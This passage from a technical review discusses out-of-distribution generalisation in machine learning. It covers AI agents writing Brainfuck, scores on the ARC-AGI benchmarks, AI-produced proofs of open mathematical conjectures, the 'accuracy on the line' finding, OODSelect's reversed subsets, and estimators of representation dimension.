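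The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, using named variables to keep track of the memory cells. In one case, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues forbade such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. GPT-5.4 had originally solved only five, so the chance to run and correct programs seems to have helped as well.

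Sonnet still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems when given a written description of the generator strategy, but it solved 64 when given a library of working Python helper functions. So it could use the strategy with ready-made tools but could not build those tools from the description.

Whether these agents generalised out of distribution depends on whether one considers the model alone or the whole system, including the interpreter. The model was mostly doing a familiar task, writing and debugging Python, but the whole system produced correct programs in a language that is rare in training data. A company with its own in-house programming language would care about the performance of the whole system.

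### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 so that each task has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after the rule is applied, and must apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape. The tasks need only basic ideas such as objects and counting, so factual knowledge gives little advantage. ARC-AGI-2 has harder tasks in the same format.

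ARC-AGI-3, the current version, launched in March 2026 and consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the games.

Scores rose quickly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2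 Astra has since reached 100% with an adapter, and that the best entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher September score to the software around the model. But according to ARC Prize, this adapter gives the model access to its own past work and no information about the games. People also remember what they have tried. The 37-point gap seems to reflect a difference in memory more than in the ability to infer new rules.

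On ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI without internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

ARC Prize (2026) argues that models cannot memorise the ARC-AGI-3 games because some of them stay hidden, but a company can still train on similar games once the format is public. The 2025 winners on ARC-AGI-2 made heavy use of artificially generated tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). For a system trained this way, a hidden task may be a new draw from a familiar distribution.

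Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over the previous Opus on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, but they do not prove it.

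*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) generates its own ARC-style tasks and tests small models separately on new examples from the training generators, the same transformations at different grid sizes, and tasks from the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Models that did well on new examples from the generators could still do badly under distribution shift.

### Open mathematical problems

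Unsolved problems in mathematics can serve as test questions whose answers cannot have been in the training data. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns expressions that are easy to define but hard to compute. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. There is a fast way to compute the determinant of a large matrix, but the proofs show that there is none for the permanent in Valiant's model of arithmetic. The next day, OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, an open question since 1969, is exactly 2.25.

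The definitions of OOD classify these results differently. A request to prove VP ≠ VNP is a familiar input, since many papers state the conjecture. But the training data describes the conjecture as open, while the correct response to the request is a complete proof. On a literal reading, this is concept shift, because the input is inside the support and P(Y | X) has changed. That is an odd way to describe solving a problem, and it arises because the definition treats whatever follows a question in the training data as its correct label.

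If the proof itself is the object to classify, it lies outside the training data, but so does almost any new page of text. The convex hull has the same problem, since it excludes nearly every ordinary test image. How near a proof is to the training data again depends on how it is represented. A new proof may use the same vocabulary as published papers but follow an argument unlike any of theirs.

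Compositional generalisation seems to fit best, because a proof combines smaller steps, but how informative that description is depends on what counts as a part. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step against a small set of fixed rules. If those rules are the parts, every possible Lean proof combines familiar parts, from a homework exercise to a proof of VP ≠ VNP. The description becomes informative only when someone fixes larger parts in advance, such as the published lemmas and techniques.

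At that level, there is some evidence that the systems did more than recombine. Root.cz reports that many recent results rest on a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that AI is creating new general tools as well as solving individual problems. Judging how much of such a framework was already in the literature requires understanding the proofs in detail. 안 (2026) reports in *수백 년 된 난제들이 무너진다*, for the Korean broadcaster SBS, that mathematicians are using AI to understand the long proofs AI produced.

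Proving theorems is a familiar task for current models, so these results involve little task novelty. They still show that AI systems can produce answers that were not in their training data. The results don't give an accuracy rate, because the published successes leave out the problems that the same systems tried and failed to solve.

### When the training data are unknown

Critics of these benchmarks object that nobody can call a task unfamiliar to a model without knowing what it trained on. Repository counts, web searches and hidden test sets show that particular material is rare or secret, but not that the training data lack something with the same structure. The earlier experiments that removed drawings from CLIP's training data showed how much the presence of similar material can matter.

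The objection that a model may have practised a task casts more doubt on its successes than on its failures. A success might come from practice, and only a few tests, such as open mathematical problems, rule out a memorised answer. A failure still counts even if the model has practised the task, although the task may be hard for reasons other than novelty, as programming in Brainfuck is.

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a network from scratch on data they generate themselves, as Lake and Baroni did with SCAN, so that they know exactly which combinations and lengths were absent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applied this approach to small language models that learned to transform strings of letters step by step. The models' reasoning broke down on new combinations of transformations and on new lengths.

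Those results are clean, but they may not carry over to large models. Liang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a similar task, and it did well on new combinations and fairly well on longer chains. However, its earlier general training had probably included many examples of reversing lists and swapping letters. Liang and colleagues controlled only the fine-tuning data, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the model generalised from short chains or already had the skills it needed. Training from scratch can distinguish the two, but it leaves out the broad training that might make large models generalise.

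A better test would be to train a large language model from scratch on ordinary text with one kind of task removed, as the CLIP experiments removed drawings from the training images. Removing a task from text is harder, because a skill such as reversing a list can appear in a program, a puzzle or a recipe, and a filter would have to recognise all of them.

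## What the link between ordinary and shifted accuracy shows

Developers can easily measure ID accuracy but often cannot measure OOD accuracy, so they want to know whether raising ID accuracy also raises OOD accuracy. Unless the shift is small, the bounds based on the distance between distributions allow two networks with the same ID accuracy to differ widely on shifted data, so they don't answer this question. On many benchmarks, though, networks with the same ID accuracy also have almost the same OOD accuracy.

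### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on a range of shifts. For each shift, they trained many models on one dataset, measured each model's accuracy on both held-out data from the same source and the shifted test set, and plotted each model as a point. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern deep networks, and they differed in their settings, amount of training data and length of training.

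The points fell close to a straight line after a change of scale called the probit transformation. It replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The new scale has no upper limit, so a straight trend doesn't have to bend as accuracy approaches 100%. The table gives R² for the fitted lines, and an R² of 1 means every point lies on the line.

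| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, collected in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes in photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
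| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

These lines differ from the diagonal on which ID and OOD accuracy are equal. A model may lose a lot of accuracy under the shift, but the loss is predictable from its ID accuracy. More training data, longer training or different settings only moved models along the line. On CIFAR-10.2, this held even for models trained on 1% of the usual data.

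The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with images from several hospitals. At the new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The linear relationship was also weak for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, especially random pixel noise, and for a version of iWildCam with a different ID split.

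### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues use a simple model to show how such a line can arise. Two equally common classes form round normal clouds in d dimensions, one centred on μ and the other on −μ, each with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1,

probit(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / σ.

The shift multiplies μ by α, adds β times a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. The OOD accuracy then satisfies

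probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · (θ·μ / σ) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ).

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. Without that term, the equation describes a straight line whose slope, α/γ, is the same for every classifier.

This argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. A spurious feature breaks that assumption, because the models learn to rely on the feature and the shift then changes it. Miller and colleagues note that the line can also disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction.

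The model also helps explain the result for pixel noise. It predicts a line if the variation in the data grows by the same factor in every direction, but pixel noise adds equal variance everywhere. The relative increase is largest in directions along which photographs barely vary, so classifiers that rely on those directions lose the most accuracy, and ID accuracy doesn't show which ones they are. When Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

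### Effective robustness

Since OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy, a high OOD score may just mean that a model is good at the task in general. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model's OOD accuracy lies above the line fitted to the accuracies of models trained only on ID data.

Suppose the line is probit(OOD) = 0.7 × probit(ID). A model with 84.1% ID accuracy should then score about 75.8% on the shifted data. If it scores 80%, its effective robustness is 4.2 percentage points. A second model with 97.7% ID accuracy should score 91.9%. If it scores 91%, its effective robustness is −0.9 points. A developer would normally still choose the second model, because it makes far fewer errors on both tests.

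Effective robustness can come from extra training data, such as the web images used to train CLIP. CLIP matches ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet, so the line predicts the same score for both on ImageNetV2. CLIP scores 5.8 points higher there, and that entire gap is a difference in effective robustness.

Miller and colleagues found that pretraining does not always have this effect. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images had higher accuracy on both tests but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied camera angles may have helped with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

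### Benchmarks that reward a spurious feature

Miller and colleagues conclude that, on shifts like those in the table, improving ID performance reliably improves OOD performance. They leave open whether this is the best way to improve it. A more optimistic reading is that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. If they were common, models that exploited them would gain accuracy on ID data and lose it on OOD data, and the line would slope downwards. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed finding that well-tuned ERM roughly matches specialised methods seems to support this reading.

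*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that both results reflect the choice of benchmarks. It calls a benchmark misspecified if the benchmark is meant to test robustness to spurious features but its shift does not make relying on them harmful. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says a test is useful only if the link between the spurious feature and the label reverses in the OOD data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

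The Gaussian model gives a rough idea of how weak is weak enough. Suppose one stable and one spurious feature are equally informative in training, and a classifier can reach 84% accuracy with either alone. The most accurate classifier on ID data gives them equal weight and reaches 92%. The table shows the effect of changing only the spurious feature's strength.

| Strength of the spurious feature at test | Classifier that uses both | Classifier that ignores it |
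|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50% | 84% |

When the spurious feature's strength is 0.8, the data have shifted, but relying on the feature still raises the classifier's accuracy. Relying on it this heavily lowers accuracy only when its strength falls below about 0.41.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses scans of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition, and a network learned to use the tube as a sign of a collapsed lung. Such a network could miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing it at a second hospital would not reveal this if most patients with collapsed lungs there also had tubes.

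Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions for revealing reliance on spurious features. Most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined still show the line. A benchmark with a strong positive line may therefore not test for reliance on spurious features. It may still test something else well, such as whether a network trained on photographs can recognise sketches.

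Whether a line appears also depends on which models a researcher compares. Suppose every model in the Gaussian example gives the two features equal weight, and the models differ only in how much irrelevant noise they have picked up. If the spurious feature becomes useless at test time, the less noisy models are still more accurate on both distributions, so the line slopes upwards. This happens even though every model would do better at test time without the spurious feature. The line disappears only if some models rely on the spurious feature less than others.

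*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that training can reverse the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST. When few training labels were wrong, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When many were wrong, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, but stopping training before the networks fitted all the wrong labels restored the positive trend.

For future benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic. Such an event might break a link between a spurious feature and the label that otherwise holds at every hospital.

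### Searching for hidden failures with OODSelect

Even when OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy across a benchmark, the benchmark can still contain many examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Suppose a cue in chest X-rays is misleading in 5% of ID scans and 20% of OOD scans. Model A ignores the cue and gets 80% of scans right whether or not the cue is misleading. Model B uses the cue, and gets 95% right when it is reliable and 40% when it is misleading. B is more accurate than A on both ID data (92% to 80%) and OOD data (84% to 80%), but on the OOD scans with a misleading cue, B gets 40% right and A gets 80%.

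In this example, we know which scans have a misleading cue. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such examples without knowing the cue. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data, and measure each model's ID accuracy.
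2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to S, and the weights end up near 0 or 1.
5. Measure the correlation again on the chosen examples, using models that played no part in choosing them.

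Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues applied this to seven test sets, using 710 to 4,200 models for each. They count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal and recommend using the largest subset that shows one. In the table below, the ordinary correlations are Pearson correlations between probit-transformed accuracies. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. The last column gives the ordinary correlation for a subset of the same size, made up of the examples that models most often got wrong.

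| Test set | All examples | Size of reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
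| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The evidence for a reversal is strongest for the X-rays, which the models classify by whether they show any abnormality, and the online comments, which they classify as toxic or not. Even in a subset of 50,000 X-rays, 70% of the total, the linear correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was −0.83 and the rank correlation was −0.87. PACS has at most a small subset in which the correlation is negative.

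Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that their conclusions hold under rank correlation, but the rank correlations in the table for hospital 5 and PACS are positive. Those two reversals may therefore depend on a few unusual models. The whole test set for hospital 5 has a correlation of 0.80 but a rank correlation of only 0.48. Outliers may also help to explain why the first figure is so high when Miller and colleagues saw no clear line on Camelyon17.

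Better models may do worse on only a minority of the examples in a large reversed subset. The method can start from the whole X-ray test set and leave out the 23% of scans on which better models gain the most. The remaining 77% may be mostly scans on which all models do about equally well, plus a minority on which better models do worse. The correlation also measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is, so a correlation near −1 could mean a loss of 30 percentage points or of one.

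### Whether the reversed subsets are artefacts

A search over thousands of examples can produce a negative correlation by chance, since each model gets some examples right by luck. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models at random, using 60% to choose the examples, 20% to choose the search settings and 20% to measure the correlations. Luck specific to the first group would not carry over to the last, so if the correlation is still negative there, models with higher ID accuracy really do tend to do worse on the chosen examples.

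A random split can still put two very similar networks on opposite sides. In a stricter check, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues kept whole architecture families separate, for instance by choosing examples with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. The reversal weakened but did not disappear. Random subsets of the same sizes as those in the table had strong positive correlations, between 0.79 and 0.99. Subsets of different sizes, each chosen by a separate search, also overlapped more than expected by chance.

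Comparing the chosen subsets with the most misclassified examples tests whether the method simply finds hard examples. For the X-rays, comments and tissue images, the correlation on the hard examples was still clearly positive at the subset sizes in the table. For VLCS and Terra Incognita, it was negative and differed from the correlation on the chosen subsets by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The difference is clearer with smaller subsets. With 1,000 images from Terra Incognita, the correlation was −0.77 for the chosen images and −0.24 for the hardest ones.

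Wrong labels are a more serious alternative explanation, because they can produce a reversal that carries over to new models. In a two-class task, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with a wrong label 10% of the time, while a model that is right 70% of the time agrees with it 30% of the time. Better models therefore score worse on mislabelled examples, whichever models the researcher holds out. Comparing the subsets with the hardest examples does not fully rule out wrong labels, because the hardest examples include both mislabelled ones and correctly labelled ones that nearly every model gets wrong.

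Tests with vision-language models provide some evidence against this explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues applied such models without training them on the ID data, and found that those with higher ID accuracy also did better on the selected images. The weakest correlation was 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS and 0.84 for Terra Incognita. If most of the reversal came from wrong labels, these models should have shown it too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the models are robust to spurious features, since the models may have seen all the images in training, or none of them.

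The selected images also have some features in common. In Terra Incognita, they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images include centred bobcats in daylight. The selected X-rays differ from the full set in patients' sex and race, in the presence of medical devices and in a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, which rises from 61% to 68%. But a common feature may not be what misled the models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent, and one described the VLCS images, which show everyday objects such as cars and chairs, as "x-ray or radiographic".

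Distance from the training data did not identify the reversed subsets either. A misleading cue can appear in an image that otherwise resembles the training images. Subsets made up of the OOD images farthest from the ID images in CLIP's representation often gave positive correlations, such as 0.52 for ten images from PACS.

These checks use held-out models but the same images, so they show that the reversal extends to other models trained on the same data, but not that it would recur on new scans from the same hospital. Testing that would require a description of the subset precise enough to pick out similar scans in advance. Running the same search on held-out ID images would also help, because wrong labels occur there too, while the spurious features should still mostly predict the label. The evidence supports the more cautious claim in the published abstract of Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues,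 that a positive line can be an artefact of averaging over different kinds of example.

### From a benchmark average to deployment

A benchmark average is a fair estimate of accuracy on new data with the same mix of cases as the test set. In the earlier example, model B would make fewer errors than model A at a hospital where the cue is misleading in 20% of scans. Model A does better once that share exceeds 27%, and at 50% its accuracy is still 80% while B's falls to 67.5%. A developer can't calculate the 27% threshold from B's benchmark average of 84% alone, and needs B's accuracy separately for scans with a reliable cue and scans with a misleading one.

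Once a developer has fitted a line to the ID and OOD accuracy of many models on a particular shift, the ID accuracy of a similar new model gives a good estimate of its OOD accuracy on that shift. The line doesn't apply to other shifts, which may have a different slope or no linear relationship at all. Average performance can also improve while performance on an important group gets worse. In the materials study, more training data lowered the ID error but raised the error on hydrogen compounds.

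Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to be wary of averaging across datasets. Noisy results can also hide a line, so its absence alone is not enough to justify choosing a benchmark. A benchmark gives better evidence about a spurious feature if its designers know what the feature is and have checked that its link to the label weakens or reverses in the test data. When nobody knows the feature, OODSelect can identify suspicious examples. But it needs labelled OOD data and hundreds of trained models, and a developer about to release a network at a new hospital will often have neither.

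## Measuring the dimension of learned representations

A developer with no labelled data from the new setting would like a warning sign that can be measured on in-distribution (ID) data alone. One candidate is the dimension of the network's representations. Researchers have often linked low dimension to good generalisation, but they measure dimension in different ways, and the same representation can score low on one measure and high on another.

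### Neighbour distances and covariance eigenvalues

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN) infers intrinsic dimension from the distances between data points. For each point, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to its second nearest, and μ = r₂/r₁. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows like its radius to the power d. If the points are evenly spread at this small scale, the ratio therefore exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d). On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions, this happens for about one point in a thousand. The value of d that makes N observed ratios most probable is

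d = N / (log μ₁ + … + log μ_N).

The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ of the data's covariance matrix, which are the variances along the perpendicular directions that PCA finds:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 6²/18 = 2. The ratio is m if m directions have equal variance and the others have none, and it is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

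A curved line can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high participation ratio. As t goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the point (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t) traces a closed curve in 100 dimensions. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one because t alone fixes the position. TwoNN gives about one if the sample is dense enough for each point's two nearest neighbours to lie close to it along the curve. But the participation ratio is 100 because the 100 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

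TwoNN can also give a higher dimension than the participation ratio. Suppose the data form ten tiny, well-separated clouds, each filling 50 dimensions. A point's nearest neighbours are in its own cloud, and shrinking the cloud does not change the ratio of their distances, so with enough points TwoNN gives about 50. Almost all the variance is between the ten centres, which span at most nine dimensions around their average, so the participation ratio is at most about nine.

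### Early measurements of layers and images

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image networks trained on ImageNet. They measured the dimension of each of seven image categories at successive layers, using 500 images per category. In most networks the estimate rose in the early layers, peaked (between 100 and 120 in two of the three network families), and then fell towards the output.

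For the last hidden layer, they used about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimated dimension ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for the older AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on the ImageNet test images, which are in-distribution, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error. An error here means that the correct class was not among the network's five best guesses.

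The representations were strongly curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18, but capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components. When Ansuini and colleagues generated normally distributed data with the same covariance, TwoNN gave an estimate about a hundred times higher.

They also found that the last-layer dimension stayed high in a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. This is compatible with the earlier finding that wide networks can memorise random labels while the representations of each class collapse towards a point, because the TwoNN estimate does not depend on the size of a cloud of points.

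Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured the dimension of the images themselves in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their estimator works like TwoNN but uses the k nearest neighbours instead of two. The figures given earlier, 13 for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10, match its results with k = 20, but k = 3 gave only 7 and 13. For ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 pixel values, the estimates were between 26 and 43.

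They tested how intrinsic dimension affects the number of training examples a network needs. To control the dimension, they used an image generator that turns 128 random numbers into an image. Fixing all but m of these numbers limits the intrinsic dimension of the images to m. They then trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart. As m rose from 16 to 128, the networks needed more training images to reach the same test error. Resizing the images, which changes only the ambient dimension, had little effect. The test images again came from the training distribution.

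The generator also provides a check on the estimator. The table shows estimates from 10,000 generated pictures of one breed.

| Numbers left free | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with k = 5 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Estimate with k = 20 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The estimator works reasonably well up to about 16 free numbers but does not distinguish 64 from 128. The true dimension of ImageNet could therefore be well above 43. Estimates also differ between methods, even on smaller datasets. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 11 from TwoNN, 7 from a method based on paths between neighbours, and 96 from a third method.

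### What the estimates respond to

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue that such estimates do not track a layer's true intrinsic dimension. As explained earlier, a typical layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of its input, so the rise that Ansuini and colleagues found in early layers cannot be a rise in true dimension. A constant bias in the estimator would preserve the direction of change, so it can't explain the rise either.

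The mismatch is clearer in language models. Their inputs are finite sequences from a finite vocabulary, so the possible inputs can be listed one by one, and any set of points that can be listed this way has dimension zero. Yet when Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts through three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimates were well above zero and rose in the early layers. They rose because the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought the ratios of those distances closer to 1. The formula gives a higher dimension when the ratios are closer to 1.

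The estimates of intrinsic dimension closely followed the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. Like the participation ratio, this entropy is high when variance is spread evenly over many directions. In practice, an estimator of intrinsic dimension may therefore partly measure how evenly variance is spread, as the participation ratio does.

A rising estimate can still describe a real change in the data's shape. If 100 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and one unit wide, neighbouring points are several units apart along the length, so the width hardly affects their distances and the estimate is close to one. If a layer then shrinks the length to one unit, the estimate rises to about two, even though the strip was always two-dimensional. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives this kind of stretching as one reason measured dimension can mislead, especially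 near the input.

The correlation between estimated dimension and accuracy holds whether or not the estimate equals the true dimension. So the correlation is weaker evidence than it first seems for a theory that explains accuracy by the true dimension.

### Convergence of a sample to its population

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* argues that when representations have a low intrinsic dimension, fewer examples are needed for a sample of them to resemble the whole population. Resemblance is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other under the most efficient (optimal) transport plan. For n independent draws from a distribution of dimension d, the distance between sample and population shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d) when d is above two. Halving it therefore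 takes about 2^d times as many examples, which is 32 times as many for d = 5 and about a million for d = 20.

Suppose the loss changes by at most L when a representation moves by one unit. Moving the sample onto the population then changes the average loss by at most L times the distance moved. Leaving out terms for label noise and chance, this gives

population loss ≤ sample loss + L · C · n^(−1/d),

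where C is a constant that depends on the distribution.

The theorem applies to a fixed network and an independent sample, but a simpler result is stronger in that case. For a bounded loss, the average loss over n fresh examples approaches the expected loss at a rate of 1/√n, whatever the dimension. With 10,000 examples and d = 20, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/d) is 0.63. Dimension could matter more for the training examples, since the network has adapted to them, but the theorem does not cover them because they are not an independent sample.

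The experiments show the predicted pattern, but these results are all in-distribution. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had a larger gap between training and test error when their final-layer dimension was higher. Pretrained vision models on ImageNet and language models on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, had higher accuracy when their final-layer dimension was lower.

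The argument does not apply directly to a shifted distribution. As a sample from P grows, its distance to P goes to zero, but its distance to Q approaches the distance between P and Q, which may be large even when the dimension is low. On Colored MNIST, a network could represent each image by a single number, its colour. The sample would converge quickly to the training distribution, but the network would still classify only 10% of the test images correctly.

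### Studies that favour higher dimension

Even for ID accuracy, the sign of the correlation with dimension depends on the measure. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the participation ratio of the final representation in 52 ImageNet classifiers. More accurate networks had higher ratios. After controlling for the number of parameters, the correlation was 0.67 when the ratio was measured on ImageNet images and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images. But the change in the ratio from the first layer to the last correlated negatively with accuracy (about −0.7), so networks whose ratio fell more, or rose less, were more accurate.

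Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for properties of ID representations that predict OOD performance. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the optimiser and other settings. All the networks had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its last hidden representation, using labelled images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They used the probe's accuracy as their measure of OOD performance. This accuracy shows whether the representation contains the information needed for new classes, but not whether the original network's answers stay correct under a shift.

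Networks whose individual classes had a higher participation ratio on CIFAR-10 did better on the new classes. ID accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor. Chou and colleagues also used an "effective dimension" D, which gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. It appears in a formula for N, the smallest number of randomly chosen directions in which the classes can still be separated linearly at least half the time:

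N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

P is the number of classes and R is the spread within each class relative to its centre. The "utility" Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the classes more than is needed to separate them. With the other terms fixed, halving D halves N, so a lower dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. But the networks with lower D and Ψ did worse on new classes.

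Chou and colleagues then compared the older and newer sets of ImageNet weights that the software library PyTorch offers for 20 architectures. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that whichever set had the higher D and Ψ would do better on nine other datasets, again measured with linear probes. The table shows three of the architectures.

| Architecture and weights | Effective dimension | ImageNet | Car models | Aircraft models |
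|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y 1.6GF, older | 11.06 | 78.0% | 53.9% | 42.8% |
| RegNet-Y 1.6GF, newer | 8.60 | 80.9% | 40.6% | 25.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50, older | 9.19 | 78.5% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50, newer | 10.59 | 81.6% | 47.5% | 28.0% |
| ViT-H/14, older | 9.89 | 85.7% | 85.5% | 46.9% |
| ViT-H/14, newer | 8.32 | 88.6% | 88.9% | 55.2% |

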